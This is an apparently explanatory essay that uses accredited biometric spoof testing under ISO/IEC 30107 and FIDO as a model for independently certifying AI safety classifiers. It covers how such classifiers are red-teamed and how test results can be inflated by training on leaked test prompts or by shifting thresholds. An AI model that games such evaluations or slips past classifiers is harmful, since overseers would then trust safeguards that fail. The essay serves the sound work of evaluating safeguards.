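# Biometric spoof testing by accredited laboratories as a model for certifying AI safety classifiers

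## Spoof detectors, AI safety classifiers and the need for outside tests

A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric system by showing its sensor a fake or altered biometric, such as a photo, a mask or a false fingerprint. Presentation attack detection (PAD), also called liveness detection or anti-spoofing, automatically distinguishes real presentations from attacks. Vendors of PAD products pay accredited laboratories, whose competence an outside body has formally recognised, to attack the products with various fakes, and buyers rely on the results. AI companies now build detectors with a comparable job, called AI safety classifiers, which read the prompts or outputs of an AI system and flag or block the harmful ones. How far the laboratory model could work for these classifiers depends on how much the two kinds of detector have in common and on one large difference between them.

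A bank's selfie check is a common use of presentation attack detection (PAD). A new customer photographs a passport and takes a selfie, and the bank's software compares the two faces. Someone who has stolen the passport could hold a printed photo of its owner up to the phone's camera. Comparing the faces does little to stop this, because both pictures show the same person. The bank also needs PAD software, which distinguishes a face from a picture of a face. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules that industry body uses to certify login and identity-checking products, covers both functions. An attacker might also bypass the camera and feed a video straight into the software. The FIDO Alliance classes this as an injection attack, a separate problem, and so far asks only that the vendor document its protections and that the laboratory check the document.

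### The ISO/IEC 30107 standards

The vocabulary and test method come from ISO/IEC 30107, a four-part series from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 1, reissued in August 2023, is the framework, which defines terms and a way of characterising attacks (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 2 contains data formats for passing on PAD results. Part 3 covers testing and reporting (ISO/IEC, 2023), and laboratories cite this part when they sell PAD tests, as in iBeta's *Biometric Spoofing/PAD Testing*.

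In part 4, ISO/IEC (2024) adapted the test method to phones and other mobile devices, for practical reasons. Manufacturers develop phones on short schedules, which can leave little time for testing. They often put the same biometric module into many models, so one test can cover several of them. A phone is also typically a closed system, so the tester sees only the final accept or reject, not the steps behind it. Part 4 includes a clause on FIDO's requirements.

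Parts 1 and 3 of the series do not standardise any detection method, and both exclude the security of the system as a whole. A vendor may therefore build its detector however it likes, and the tester counts the spoofs that get through. A scheme owner such as the FIDO Alliance sets the pass mark and issues the certificate.

### AI safety classifiers

An AI safety classifier can check the prompts sent to an AI system, the system's outputs, or both. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta, can be used in any of these ways. It classifies text and images as safe or unsafe and lists the categories of harm involved. According to Meta's description of the model, which NVIDIA hosts, filtering prompts catches unsafe content before the main model responds, while filtering outputs lets the main model try to answer a risky prompt safely and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some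 of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering outputs did, but it also increased refusals more.

Llama Guard 4 comes with a fixed list of harms, but two newer classifiers let the customer write the policy. OpenAI released the first, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) that reason from a written policy to a label. In spring 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for products with teenage users. Mistral AI released the second, Shieldstral, in August 2026. According to its *Introducing Shieldstral*, the customer asks a yes-or-no question about a prompt, a response or an image, such as whether it promotes physical violence, and the model returns a score between no and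 yes.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, guard the company's own Claude models in two stages. Anthropic explains that a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic by reading the activity inside Claude's network while it processes an exchange. The probe passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier.

Spoof detectors and safety classifiers are both yes-or-no detectors, and both face opponents who adapt. In part 3 of its standard, ISO/IEC described attackers as people who will try to find and exploit any weakness. It concluded that there are so many possible kinds of fake that it may be impossible to find a representative set, so nobody can assume that error rates measured on one set of attacks apply to another. This is surely even more true of the ways to word a harmful request.

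The analogy is limited because an attack is harder to define for a safety classifier than for a spoof detector. A laboratory knows that a mask is a spoof because its own staff made it. Whether a prompt is harmful is a judgement under some policy, and the policy varies with the product. Mistral AI gives the example of material that is acceptable in a tool for security researchers but harmful on a service for people in mental distress. Anyone who tests a safety classifier therefore has to settle the policy first.

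### How testers count the errors

PAD testers use two basic error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector classifies as real. A species is all the fakes made by the same method, differing only in the person copied. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real presentations that the detector classifies as attacks. If a detector passes 6 of 100 attempts with printed photos and rejects 4 of 200 honest customers, its APCER for printed photos is 6% and its BPCER is 2%.

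These rates describe the detector alone, but a thief also has to get past the face comparison. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) covers the whole system. It is the share of attacks of one species that the system accepts as the enrolled person. If the face comparison rejects 2 of the 6 printed photos that got past the detector, 4 of the original 100 attempts succeed and the IAPAR is 4%. On a closed device, the tester can usually measure only the IAPAR.

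For a safety classifier, the corresponding pair is the miss rate, the share of harmful items let through, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items flagged. For example, Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful English-language outputs in Meta's test set, a miss rate of 31%, and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

A PAD tester would object that Meta's 69% is an average over thirteen categories of harm, each with equal weight. An average can hide a complete failure on one type of attack, as the example in Part 3 shows. Two systems face ten species of attack, and one detects 90% of all the attacks while the other detects 85%. The system with the higher average stops nine species completely and never stops the tenth, so an attacker who learns of the tenth can get in every time. ISO/IEC therefore had testers rate each species separately. A category of harm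 is not quite the same as a method of attack, but the objection still applies, because a classifier with an average miss rate of 31% could miss nearly everything in one category.

Either pair of rates also depends on a threshold. A detector typically computes a score, and someone decides how high the score must be before the system blocks. A stricter threshold lets fewer attacks through but turns away more honest users. Christoph Busch, who convenes the ISO working group responsible for these standards, describes this as a trade-off between security and convenience. In *Presentation Attack Detection*, Busch (2024) advises against reporting only the point where the two rates are equal. The better practice is to state one rate at a fixed value of the other, such as the BPCER at the threshold where the APCER is 5%. Shieldstral's score works the same way, with the customer choosing the threshold.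 A developer who changed the threshold between counting misses and counting false alarms could report few of each, although no single threshold achieves both. The FIDO Alliance prevents this by letting the vendor choose the threshold but requiring it to stay fixed during the test.

### Physical fakes and digital copies

So far a safety classifier looks like a spoof detector for text, but the attacks on the two are very different. Someone has to make a new mask for each face, which takes time and money. Busch gives the price of one custom silicone mask as more than 3,000 US dollars. Even masks from the same workshop differ, and ISO/IEC noted that fakes of one species can have different success rates because production varies and so do the people copied. Results also depend on the tester's skill and how the tester holds the fake, so a different tester may get a higher or lower error rate with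 the same method.

Recording attacks once and replaying them to every product is generally impractical in PAD testing. Many products have extra sensors of their own, and even a slight change in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Testers therefore have to present the physical fakes to the device every time.

A prompt has none of these properties. It is a string of characters, and every copy is identical. A tester can therefore give the same 10,000 prompts to every classifier on the market in an afternoon, under the same conditions. But a developer who has the test prompts can add them, correctly labeled, to the training data. The next version of the classifier may then score very well on them even if it is no better at catching harmful requests in general.

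The difference is one of degree. A PAD vendor who learns the recipe for a fake (the standard itself uses the word "recipe") can make copies, record them on its own sensor and train on the recordings. This costs some money, and the copies will still differ somewhat from the laboratory's own fakes. A developer with a leaked list of prompts has the actual test prompts at no cost.

*Opir* (2026), a paper on a competing classifier, reports that AprielGuard, a safety classifier from the software company ServiceNow, was trained on data that includes Salad-Bench, a public safety benchmark. There is nothing improper about this, since good training data is scarce and the benchmark is free to use. But a buyer could now learn very little from a high AprielGuard score on Salad-Bench.

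### Why the developer's own figures are not enough

Developers of safety classifiers publish results, but each measures something different. Meta used an in-house test set and left out competitors' models because, it said, they typically follow different safety policies and so can't be compared directly. In a newer method from Anthropic, Claude rates each conversation after replying. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with 1% false positives. Because the method is measured against another classifier, a harmful conversation that both overlook does not count as a miss.

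*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that its system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or about 500 refusals in a million exchanges. It also reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, in which no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. That is respectable evidence of strength, but a buyer cannot calculate a miss rate from it to compare with Meta's 31%.

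These figures may all be accurate, but a buyer has to rely on a developer that has a product to promote and that chose the test items, the definition of harm, the threshold and which results to publish. Mistral AI says it kept all its evaluation samples out of Shieldstral's training data, which is the right practice, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. A regulator would be in a harder position, because it would have to hold several developers to one standard when each had used a different test.

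Self-assessment can also go wrong when a company isn't trying to flatter itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against bioweapons misuse had been off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded a verdict it had issued in February. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, but for months anyone relying on the earlier verdict was relying on a mistake. A laboratory test of the classifier would probably not have caught this failure, because such a test measures how well a detector works, not whether it is switched on.

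Biometrics had a similar problem. ISO/IEC observed in part 1 that the risk of spoofing had limited the use of biometrics where no attendant is watching, and the remedies it listed include independently evaluated mechanisms. Slides from the FIDO Alliance (2025) list the lack of certified biometric products as one of the problems its programme set out to address, and describe PAD as "still not a solved problem".

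FIDO's rules let a vendor attest to its own false accept rate, which is how often the system mistakes one person for another when neither is trying to cheat. The laboratory then checks that its own measurements are consistent with the claim. The rules have no such option for presentation attacks, so the laboratory has to measure their success rate itself. The reason is probably the one given in part 3. Ordinary matching errors should be about as frequent with a different group of test subjects, so a vendor's honest measurement is likely to hold elsewhere. But an attack's success rate depends on who is attacking and with what, and a vendor attacking its own product is a poor substitute for an outside attacker.

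Results from an outside test still depend on the tester. ISO/IEC cautioned that different laboratories will not necessarily reproduce one another's error rates, so a buyer who asks for an independent result also needs to know which laboratory produced it and who judged that laboratory competent.

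## How laboratories are accredited and what their certificates say

In the United States, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), run by the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), judges whether biometrics laboratories are competent. It audits them against ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, but does not test biometric products itself. A buyer who relies on a spoof test therefore trusts NVLAP to assess the laboratory, the laboratory to test the product, and sometimes a scheme owner such as the FIDO Alliance to review the result and issue a certificate.

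### What the accreditor checks

iBeta, a laboratory in Aurora, Colorado, is a convenient example because many of its papers are public. NVLAP first accredited it for biometric testing in 2011, according to iBeta's *Biometrics Capability Statement*. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025) for iBeta ran from September 8, 2025 to September 30, 2026. With it NIST attested to two things: "technical competence for a defined scope" and a working quality management system, meaning documented procedures for how the laboratory does and checks its work.

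The scope of accreditation lists standards, each in a particular edition. For iBeta, NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2021) listed parts 1, 3 and 4 of ISO/IEC 30107 and three standards on measuring biometric performance. A laboratory that wants to test to another standard must have its scope extended. BixeLab, another laboratory accredited by NVLAP, did this for a standard on demographic bias, according to *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing* on the trade news site Biometric Update. The article added that the accreditation would expire on June 30 unless renewed.

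An accredited laboratory may also sell services outside its scope of accreditation. iBeta's services page, *Independent Biometrics Testing & Certifications*, marks three such services with an asterisk: FIDO testing, certifying biometrics used to prescribe controlled drugs electronically, and collecting biometric data from volunteers. Its spoof tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3 have no asterisk. Other organizations oversee some of iBeta's work. The FIDO Alliance accredits laboratories for FIDO testing itself, and iBeta holds separate approvals from Mastercard and Android. But a buyer who sees "NVLAP-accredited" on a letterhead can't assume that NVLAP has assessed the service they are buying.

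NVLAP's audits seem fairly thorough within their scope. In a 2021 interview for Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*, Gail Audette, then iBeta's biometrics project manager, said that NIST reviewed and approved all of iBeta's procedures, and even the statements about spoof detection on its website. She said audits moved to a two-year schedule after the initial approval.

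Accreditation covered how iBeta ran its tests, but the auditor let the laboratory choose how difficult the attacks should be. iBeta then sold tests at Level 1 and Level 2. The auditor told Audette that offering a harder Level 3 was a business decision, and iBeta decided against it, partly because of the cost to vendors and partly because it doubted it could repeat the test fairly for the next vendor. It did launch Level 3 for faces in June 2025, as Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reported.

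### What it means to conform to ISO/IEC 30107-3

iBeta's levels sound like grades in the ISO standard, and the laboratory has presented them that way. In a comparison of its services, iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), it wrote that ISO 30107 "establishes two main levels" of PAD testing. The numbered clauses of part 3 contain no Level 1 or Level 2. They do grade attacks by the effort an attacker needs, but Audette traced iBeta's levels to a scheme of levels A, B and C that Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher, had proposed.

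Those clauses contain no pass mark for products either. The Czech standards database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh (2024) reproduces the 2023 text as *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3*. Its conformance clause applies to evaluations, which the tester must plan, carry out and report according to the mandatory requirements. The tester must describe the product with all its settings, explain how the laboratory made the fakes and report results for each species. A test can conform even if the product fails to stop any attack, as long as the laboratory reports this properly.

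"This product conforms to ISO/IEC 30107-3" is therefore a misleading shorthand. At most it means that a laboratory tested the product by the standard's method and that the product stayed within limits from another source, such as the laboratory, the contract or a scheme owner. For example, iBeta's tests have included a limit on false alarms, which Biometric Update's *Daon and Innovatrics each ace biometric PAD tests by iBeta* gives as a BPCER of 15%. Even a perfect result covers only the attacks used in the test.

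In a March 2019 audit, NIST made iBeta change its term for its results from "certification" to "compliance", according to Biometric Update's *Suprema's BioStation 3 gets biometric PAD level 1 conformance stamp from iBeta*. iBeta said the tests stayed the same except for a stricter limit on rejecting honest users. "Compliance" is better because it doesn't suggest that a scheme owner has approved the product. But it still sounds like a property of the product, even though the standard sets requirements only for the test.

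### Letters, certificates and Common Criteria evaluations

Vendors advertise three kinds of document as proof of spoof resistance, and some are much stronger evidence than others. The simplest is a confirmation letter from the laboratory. In July 2024, iBeta tested the BioStation 3, a face-recognition device that controls access to buildings, for its maker Suprema. In its letter, quoted by Biometric Update, iBeta wrote that it had used only simple, readily available methods, "in accordance with the contract", and that none of its 360 attacks had succeeded. The letter is useful evidence, but Suprema and iBeta had agreed on the strength of the attacks themselves, and no scheme owner endorsed the result.

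The FIDO Alliance, which owns the scheme, certifies products that meet published pass marks for matching errors as well as for spoofs. It issued a certificate to the vendor iProov for Dynamic Liveness, its face verification product (FIDO Alliance, 2024). The certificate lists the level, three error rates, the versions of FIDO's rules and the name of the laboratory, Ingenium Biometrics. It dates the laboratory's evaluation June 27 and FIDO's approval July 24. Only FIDO decides whether to certify a product, and its accreditation policy (FIDO Alliance, 2019) forbids laboratories to tell anyone, including the vendor, that a product has or has not been certified.

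Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC standard summarises how it applies to spoof detection. The evaluator first runs a functional test, which measures error rates much as other PAD tests do and may use a standard set of fakes. The evaluator then carries out a vulnerability assessment, trying to get past the detector by any means within an agreed limit on the attacker's effort. That limit takes account of time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product. The evaluator starts with typical, well-known attacks and then develops more.

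In a Common Criteria evaluation, a product fails if the evaluator builds a "golden fake", one that reproducibly gets past it, whatever the product's average error rate in the functional test. FIDO, by contrast, allows a few successful attacks with each species. The Common Criteria rule reflects the real danger better, because a thief needs only one method that works. But it makes the verdict depend heavily on the evaluator's ingenuity, so a pass from a mediocre evaluator may mean little.

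### How FIDO supervises its laboratories

A laboratory that wants to run FIDO tests needs FIDO's own accreditation, which requires compliance with ISO/IEC 17025. The simplest way to show compliance is with an existing accreditation, such as one from NVLAP. The FIDO Alliance's *Laboratory Accreditation Process* also allows a laboratory without one to demonstrate compliance directly to FIDO. FIDO accepts a Common Criteria licence as evidence of technical skill, but only with proof of biometric work, because the licence alone "does not show any biometric competence".

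FIDO also requires the laboratory to have at least two years' experience of testing with live subjects and some previous experience with presentation attacks. At least one employee must pass an exam on FIDO's specifications, test procedures and policies. The accreditation covers one site and lasts three years.

The FIDO Biometric Secretariat supervises individual tests. Before a test, the laboratory must get the Secretariat's approval for its test plan and its choice of attack species. Afterwards the Secretariat reads the laboratory's report and approves it, rejects it or asks for clarification. NVLAP has no comparable role in testing individual products, so a confirmation letter lacks this check that a FIDO certificate includes.

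The FIDO Alliance also requires the Secretariat to keep the attacks "relatively equivalent" across laboratories. Otherwise, a vendor could choose the laboratory with the weakest fakes, and every other FIDO laboratory would have to recognise the results without further investigation. But FIDO's requirements include no method for measuring equivalence. The Secretariat works from plans, recipes and reports, but masks made to the same recipe can differ in quality.

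A certification scheme for AI safety classifiers would avoid this problem if every laboratory used the same prompts. The problem would return once laboratories wrote their own attacks, because some would employ more skilled attackers than others.

### Versions, updates and expiry

iBeta's letter to Suprema is precise about what the laboratory tested: a BioStation 3 with firmware v1.3.1 and version 1.0.0 of a named algorithm. The results for Daon and Innovatrics are just as specific. Daon's belongs to version 5.1.0.28 of its face server, and Innovatrics's to version 4.0 of its toolkit on Android phones and version 2.2 on iPhones. If Suprema had released new firmware the following week, iBeta's letter would not have covered it. A buyer therefore has to compare the version in the letter with the version on sale.

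FIDO requires certificates to include the product's name and version, but iProov's certificate has only the name. Under FIDO's certification policy (FIDO Alliance, 2024), a vendor of a biometric component, such as a fingerprint sensor for phones, can list the changes it expects to make after certification in an "Allowed Integration Document", which the laboratory reviews. For other changes, the vendor needs either a "delta certification", which updates the existing certificate, or a new certificate.

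| Change to a certified component | What FIDO requires |
|---|---|
| A change listed in the Allowed Integration Document | Nothing further |
| Minor software change with no effect on matching | Delta certification, with a written justification from the vendor |
| Minor hardware change with no effect on performance | Delta certification, with a written justification and the vendor's own test data, which the laboratory reviews |
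| Major software change that affects matching, with the same sensor | Delta certification, with a laboratory retest on data from the earlier test, provided the vendor has not received the biometric data |
| Major hardware change, any hardware change that affects performance, or any software change with a new sensor | New certification |

The rule here most relevant to AI limits the reuse of old test data. A laboratory may agree to give a vendor the biometric data from a test, but FIDO then no longer accepts those data for a retest, presumably because the vendor could have tuned the new software to them. Careful AI developers similarly use a withheld set, which consists of test items that a model's developers never see.

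Face verification products have a looser rule, perhaps because they are often online services that vendors update frequently. If the vendor makes a significant software update, or someone finds a vulnerability, the vendor must send FIDO an analysis of the impact. FIDO then decides whether the product needs a delta certification, a new certification or neither. But the vendor judges which updates are significant, so many small, unreported updates could add up to a product very different from the version tested.

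FIDO also requires a new certification for these products after three years, with a six-month grace period. iProov's certificate, issued on July 24, 2024, expires on January 24, 2028, a date that apparently includes the grace period. The policy does not list an expiry date among the contents of a component certificate.

Stricter requirements don't cancel existing certificates either. When FIDO publishes a new version of its requirements, it normally stops accepting the old one for new and delta certifications after six months. The FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* gives December 2, 2024 as the cutoff for version 3.0. A component that passed under version 3.0 can apparently remain certified as long as its design stays the same, even if attackers now use newer methods.

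If FIDO learns of a problem, it can suspend a certificate after giving the vendor at least 30 days' notice. It removes the product from its public list without announcing the suspension, and it can revoke the certificate after 180 days. A buyer should therefore check FIDO's list rather than rely on the vendor's copy of the certificate.

Version rules would be harder to apply to an AI safety classifier. Its developer can retrain it without changing any hardware, and where customers write the policy, they can change what the classifier blocks without changing its version. A certificate would have to cover a particular combination of model, policy and threshold.

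### Who pays and who may publish

The vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it for the test. A FIDO certificate carries a separate fee, which the FIDO Alliance's *Biometric Component Certification* page lists as $12,000 for members and $15,600 for others. Laboratories have a reason to be lenient because vendors choose which one to pay, and a laboratory with a reputation for failing products may lose customers. FIDO adds a little to this pressure, since it may revoke the accreditation of a laboratory that has tested no FIDO products for three years.

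Vendors also help write the rules. The four editors of FIDO's current biometric requirements include one from iProov and one from Amazon. This is common in standards work and brings in people who know the technology, but it means companies facing the test help decide how hard it is.

A buyer can't easily check whether these incentives have affected a result. Under FIDO's rules, the laboratory gives its report to the vendor first and then to FIDO, and only the vendor may share it with anyone else. The laboratory keeps the detailed log of every attempt, which FIDO can ask to see. The public normally sees only the certificate, and a vendor can keep even that confidential.

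Failures are harder still to find. The FIDO Secretariat compiles figures for FIDO and its working groups on how many vendors applied and how many received certificates, but the figures do not name the vendors. A vendor whose product fails does not have to tell its customers, and it may improve the product and try again. The published results are therefore almost all passes, and they probably make spoof detectors as a group look better than they are. The same would happen with AI safety classifiers if their developers controlled the reports.

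Accreditation counters some of this. A vendor may not own a FIDO laboratory without FIDO's agreement. The laboratory may not test a product that it helped to design, although it may help with debugging before the official test. When it applies for accreditation, it must tell FIDO what share of its revenue comes from each of its ten largest vendor customers. FIDO sets no maximum, so a laboratory could earn half its income from one vendor without breaking a rule. Laboratories must also keep their records for three years and try to report any security vulnerability they find to both FIDO and the vendor within 48 hours.

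NIST has occasionally gone further and corrected vendors. Audette recalled that after one vendor made a claim it was not supposed to make, NIST's press office contacted the company to have its website changed. Such corrections help with false advertising, but they don't address weak tests that vendors describe accurately.

The largest gap is that accreditation does not directly measure how good a laboratory is at attacking products. FIDO can order a "proficiency assessment" at any time, but it follows the same steps as a routine renewal: an application, a review by the Secretariat, training and an exam. None of these steps involves giving several laboratories the same product with a known weakness and seeing which of them find it. Such a test would be easy to run for AI safety classifiers, because a scheme owner could send every laboratory an identical copy of a deliberately flawed one.

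Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a laboratory follows its procedures, but weaker evidence that it would catch what a determined attacker would find. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab addresses market confusion around biometrics testing with new resources*, BixeLab calls accreditation only a baseline for choosing a laboratory, even though it has an interest in promoting its own. Buyers who can afford it can also commission their own tests. Some of iBeta's customers, whom Audette called "good customers", commission head-to-head "bake-offs" between competing products for a particular use. A buyer who pays for the test can choose the laboratory and insist on seeing the failures.

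## How the attacks are chosen, made and scored

An accredited laboratory has to decide how many fakes to make, how good they should be and how many may succeed before the product fails. FIDO's rules set most of these numbers. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the rules, from January 2025, as active. A full spoof test under these rules involves 14 species of attack, 15 volunteers, 210 fakes and 2,100 attempts.

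### Grading attacks by what the attacker needs

The laboratory first picks six species of attack from Level A and eight from Level B. These levels are based on attack potential, a measure used in security evaluation of how capable an attacker has to be, given their knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The method that the FIDO Alliance started from has six factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product, equipment, and how hard it is to get hold of the victim's biometric. An evaluator scores the factors separately for working out an attack and for carrying it out.

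FIDO simplified this by grading each attack only once and no longer scoring knowledge of the product or access to it, since anyone can buy a phone and study it. A Level A attack takes a layman no more than a day, with ordinary equipment and a photo or fingerprint that is easy to obtain. A Level B attack may need a week, some proficiency, specialised equipment or a better source, such as a video of the victim. A Level C attack needs more than a week, an expert, custom-made equipment or a source that is difficult to get. One demanding factor is enough to raise the level, so an attack that takes an hour but needs an expert belongs in Level C.

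For face recognition, a printed photo is a Level A attack, a paper mask is Level B and a silicone mask is Level C. FIDO's test covers only Levels A and B, so a FIDO certificate is no evidence that a product can detect a silicone mask.

The grades also go out of date. An attack gets easier when someone releases a cheap tool for it, even if the fake is no different. In August 2023 FIDO added deepfake videos to Levels A and B, and Level A now includes videos that a cheap tool can make from a single photo. FIDO expects to move other attacks to lower levels as knowledge of them spreads.

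### Choosing and making the fakes

FIDO defines a species narrowly. Photos from two models of printer count as two species, and so do photos with and without digital retouching. A laboratory could in principle fill all six Level A places with printed photos that a detector would treat almost alike. The main safeguard is that the FIDO Secretariat has to approve the laboratory's choice.

The laboratory must tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology, so it needs access to the product before choosing them. For example, a face on a phone screen may be invisible to an infrared camera, so a laboratory testing one would need a different attack. Tailoring makes the test more realistic, because a serious attacker would do the same. But it also means two certified products have not faced the same attacks, so a small difference between their error rates means little.

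The 15 volunteers must be adults, with 25–40% in each of three age bands and 40–60% of each sex. The laboratory makes one fake of each species for each volunteer, 210 in all, from recipes it must send the vendor well in advance.

A badly made fake would make the product look better than it is, so the laboratory checks each fake or batch before using it. One way is to present the fake to another biometric system that has no spoof detection and see whether that system matches it to the volunteer. The laboratory must describe its method in its report and should replace fakes that wear out.

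In 2021 FIDO cut the number of volunteers from 25 to 15 and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 4* (2023), which covers mobile devices, also raised the recommended minimum from three species to six. Using more species improves the test, but using fewer volunteers weakens it statistically, because it means fewer fakes of each species.

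### The attempts and the pass marks

The tester presents each fake ten times, with natural variation in how they hold it. FIDO calls each attempt a "transaction" because it can include several looks at the camera before the product accepts or rejects. Fifteen fakes presented ten times each make 150 attempts per species, or 2,100 for all 14 species.

If the product does not respond to a fake, the attempt counts as a blocked attack. If the product does not react to a material at all, the tester may stop after three fakes and record a rate of 0%. A perfect score for one species can therefore be based on far fewer than 150 attempts, although the laboratory has to disclose this in its report.

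The pass marks apply to the IAPAR, the attacks' success rate against the whole system, and depend on the type of certificate:

| Certificate | Highest IAPAR allowed | Successful attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% for each species | 22 of 150 |
| Biometric component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% for each species | 10 of 150 |
| Remote face verification, both levels | 7% for each species and 4% overall | 10 of 150, and 84 of 2,100 |

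The overall limit matters for face verification because a product that let through ten attacks of every species would let through 140 in total, far more than the 84 allowed. FIDO's text is inconsistent about the boundary. One clause requires less than 4%, while a note allows exactly 4%, which gives the figure of 84.

These limits look lenient. FIDO requires face verification services to cut a user off after five transactions. If a type of fake succeeded 7% of the time and each try were independent, an attacker with five tries would get in about 30% of the time.

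The FIDO Alliance answers that test results vary by chance, so a vendor who wants to be sure of passing will build a product that does much better than the limit. If attacks of every species succeeded 5% of the time, the product would stay within the limit of 10 successes in 150 attempts on any one species about 87% of the time, but it would do so on all 14 species only about 14% of the time. A vendor who doesn't want to pay for repeated tests therefore has to aim for an attack success rate well below 5%.

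FIDO applies a stricter statistical test to false rejections of real users than to spoofs, the error that lets thieves in. For false rejections, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to be below the limit, which allows for sampling error. For spoofs, FIDO compares only the raw count with the limit. Ten successful spoofs in 150 attempts would give an upper end above 8%, so the product would fail under the rule for false rejections.

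The limits used to be looser. A draft from January 2018 allowed one species in each level to exceed 20%, as long as every species stayed below 50%. FIDO tightened the requirement to 7% in August 2020, and a year later it added the easier 15% level.

### Why each species has its own limit

FIDO applies its 15% limit to each attack species separately, so a product fails at the 23rd success within any one species. If the limit applied to all 2,100 attempts together, it would allow 315 successes. A product could then accept all 300 attacks from two species and still pass if it blocked the other twelve.

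ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) makes the same point with an example of two systems. One stops nine species completely and never stops the tenth, while the other lets some attacks of every species through. But if something else keeps attackers from using the tenth species, as a guard at the door who would notice a mask might, the first system is the better choice. Separate results for each species are therefore useful to a buyer as well as to whoever sets the pass mark.

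Buyers rarely see the success rates for individual species. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a single IAPAR for each face verification product, such as 0.00% for iProov's and 1.76% for Candour's. The 1.76% is presumably an average over all species, because it matches 37 successes in 2,100 attempts but no whole number of successes in 150. If no species exceeded its limit of ten successes, those 37 came from at least four species. A buyer can't tell which species they were, or whether they include the attacks most likely in the buyer's own business. The laboratory's confidential report gives the rate for the most successful species.

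### iBeta's three levels

iBeta limits the attacker's time, money and skill more explicitly than FIDO does. The table combines the limits in iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* with the numbers in its recent letters, for tests of the detector alone.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per species | 8 hours | 24 hours | 56 hours |
| Materials | Up to $30 | Up to $300 | No fixed limit given |
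| Tester's experience | None | At least one earlier test with the same kind of biometric | At least ten earlier tests and 16 hours of research |
| Species | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Attempts per species | 150 | 150 | 150 on each phone |
| Successful attacks tolerated | None | 1% | 5% |
| Rejections of real users tolerated | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Level 1 represents an attacker with no expertise and ordinary home or office equipment. At Level 2, the tester can afford a 3D printer or a latex mask. Level 3 includes resin masks that cost thousands of dollars, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti's passive biometric liveness detection first to pass iBeta Level 3 PAD*.

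The hardest test tolerates the most failures because an expert with a very good mask and a week to prepare will probably get through sometimes, while a printed photo should never fool a product. Biometric Update reported that the 5% limit at Level 3 applies to each species separately. That would allow seven successful attacks in 150 attempts, but the article mentions only up to 20 attempts per species, which would allow one. iBeta doesn't specify whether the 1% limit at Level 2 applies to each species, which would allow one success in 150, or to the whole test, which would allow seven in 750.

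Three recent letters from iBeta, one for each level, report that no attacks succeeded. The *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) covers 900 attacks in August 2026, the *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025) covers 750, and the *Shufti Pro PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) covers 900, split between two phones. The Iris ID device had passed Level 1 five months before it passed Level 2, but iBeta (2025) tested version 2.4.2 of its software at Level 1 and version 2.5.3 at Level 2, so the two letters don't show that any one version passed both.

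The total number of attacks can be misleading when a laboratory tests the whole system, including the face comparison. For these tests, iBeta uses six volunteers and ten attempts per fake. iBeta's *Nubarium PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports 300 attacks, or 60 per species. iBeta's *VU Security Levels 1 and 2 Retest Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports 960, but iBeta spread them over 13 species and two phones, so each Level 1 species had an average of only 30 attempts on each phone.

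Like FIDO, iBeta doesn't let vendors choose the attacks. It said in 2022 that it chooses the species of fake for each product after a "readiness review". It picks them as uniformly as it can, but adapts them where necessary. For example, if a product asks the user to blink or smile, the fakes have to do so too.

iBeta's levels don't line up with FIDO's, even though iBeta's 2022 comparison likened its Level 2 to FIDO's Level B and gave latex masks as an example of both. FIDO's current rules put masks made of specialised materials in Level C, outside its test. The two schemes also differ on fingerprints. iBeta accepts casts that willing volunteers make with their own fingers, because better fakes make for a harder test. FIDO excludes these casts for now and starts from prints or images that an attacker might plausibly obtain. A buyer who is worried about masks will learn more from an iBeta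 Level 2 letter, whereas a FIDO certificate covers a wider range of cheap attacks.

### What a clean result shows

If no attack succeeds in 150 attempts, the true success rate could still be above zero. Call that rate *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 150 fail is (1 − *p*)^150. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

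(1 − *p*)^150 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.02

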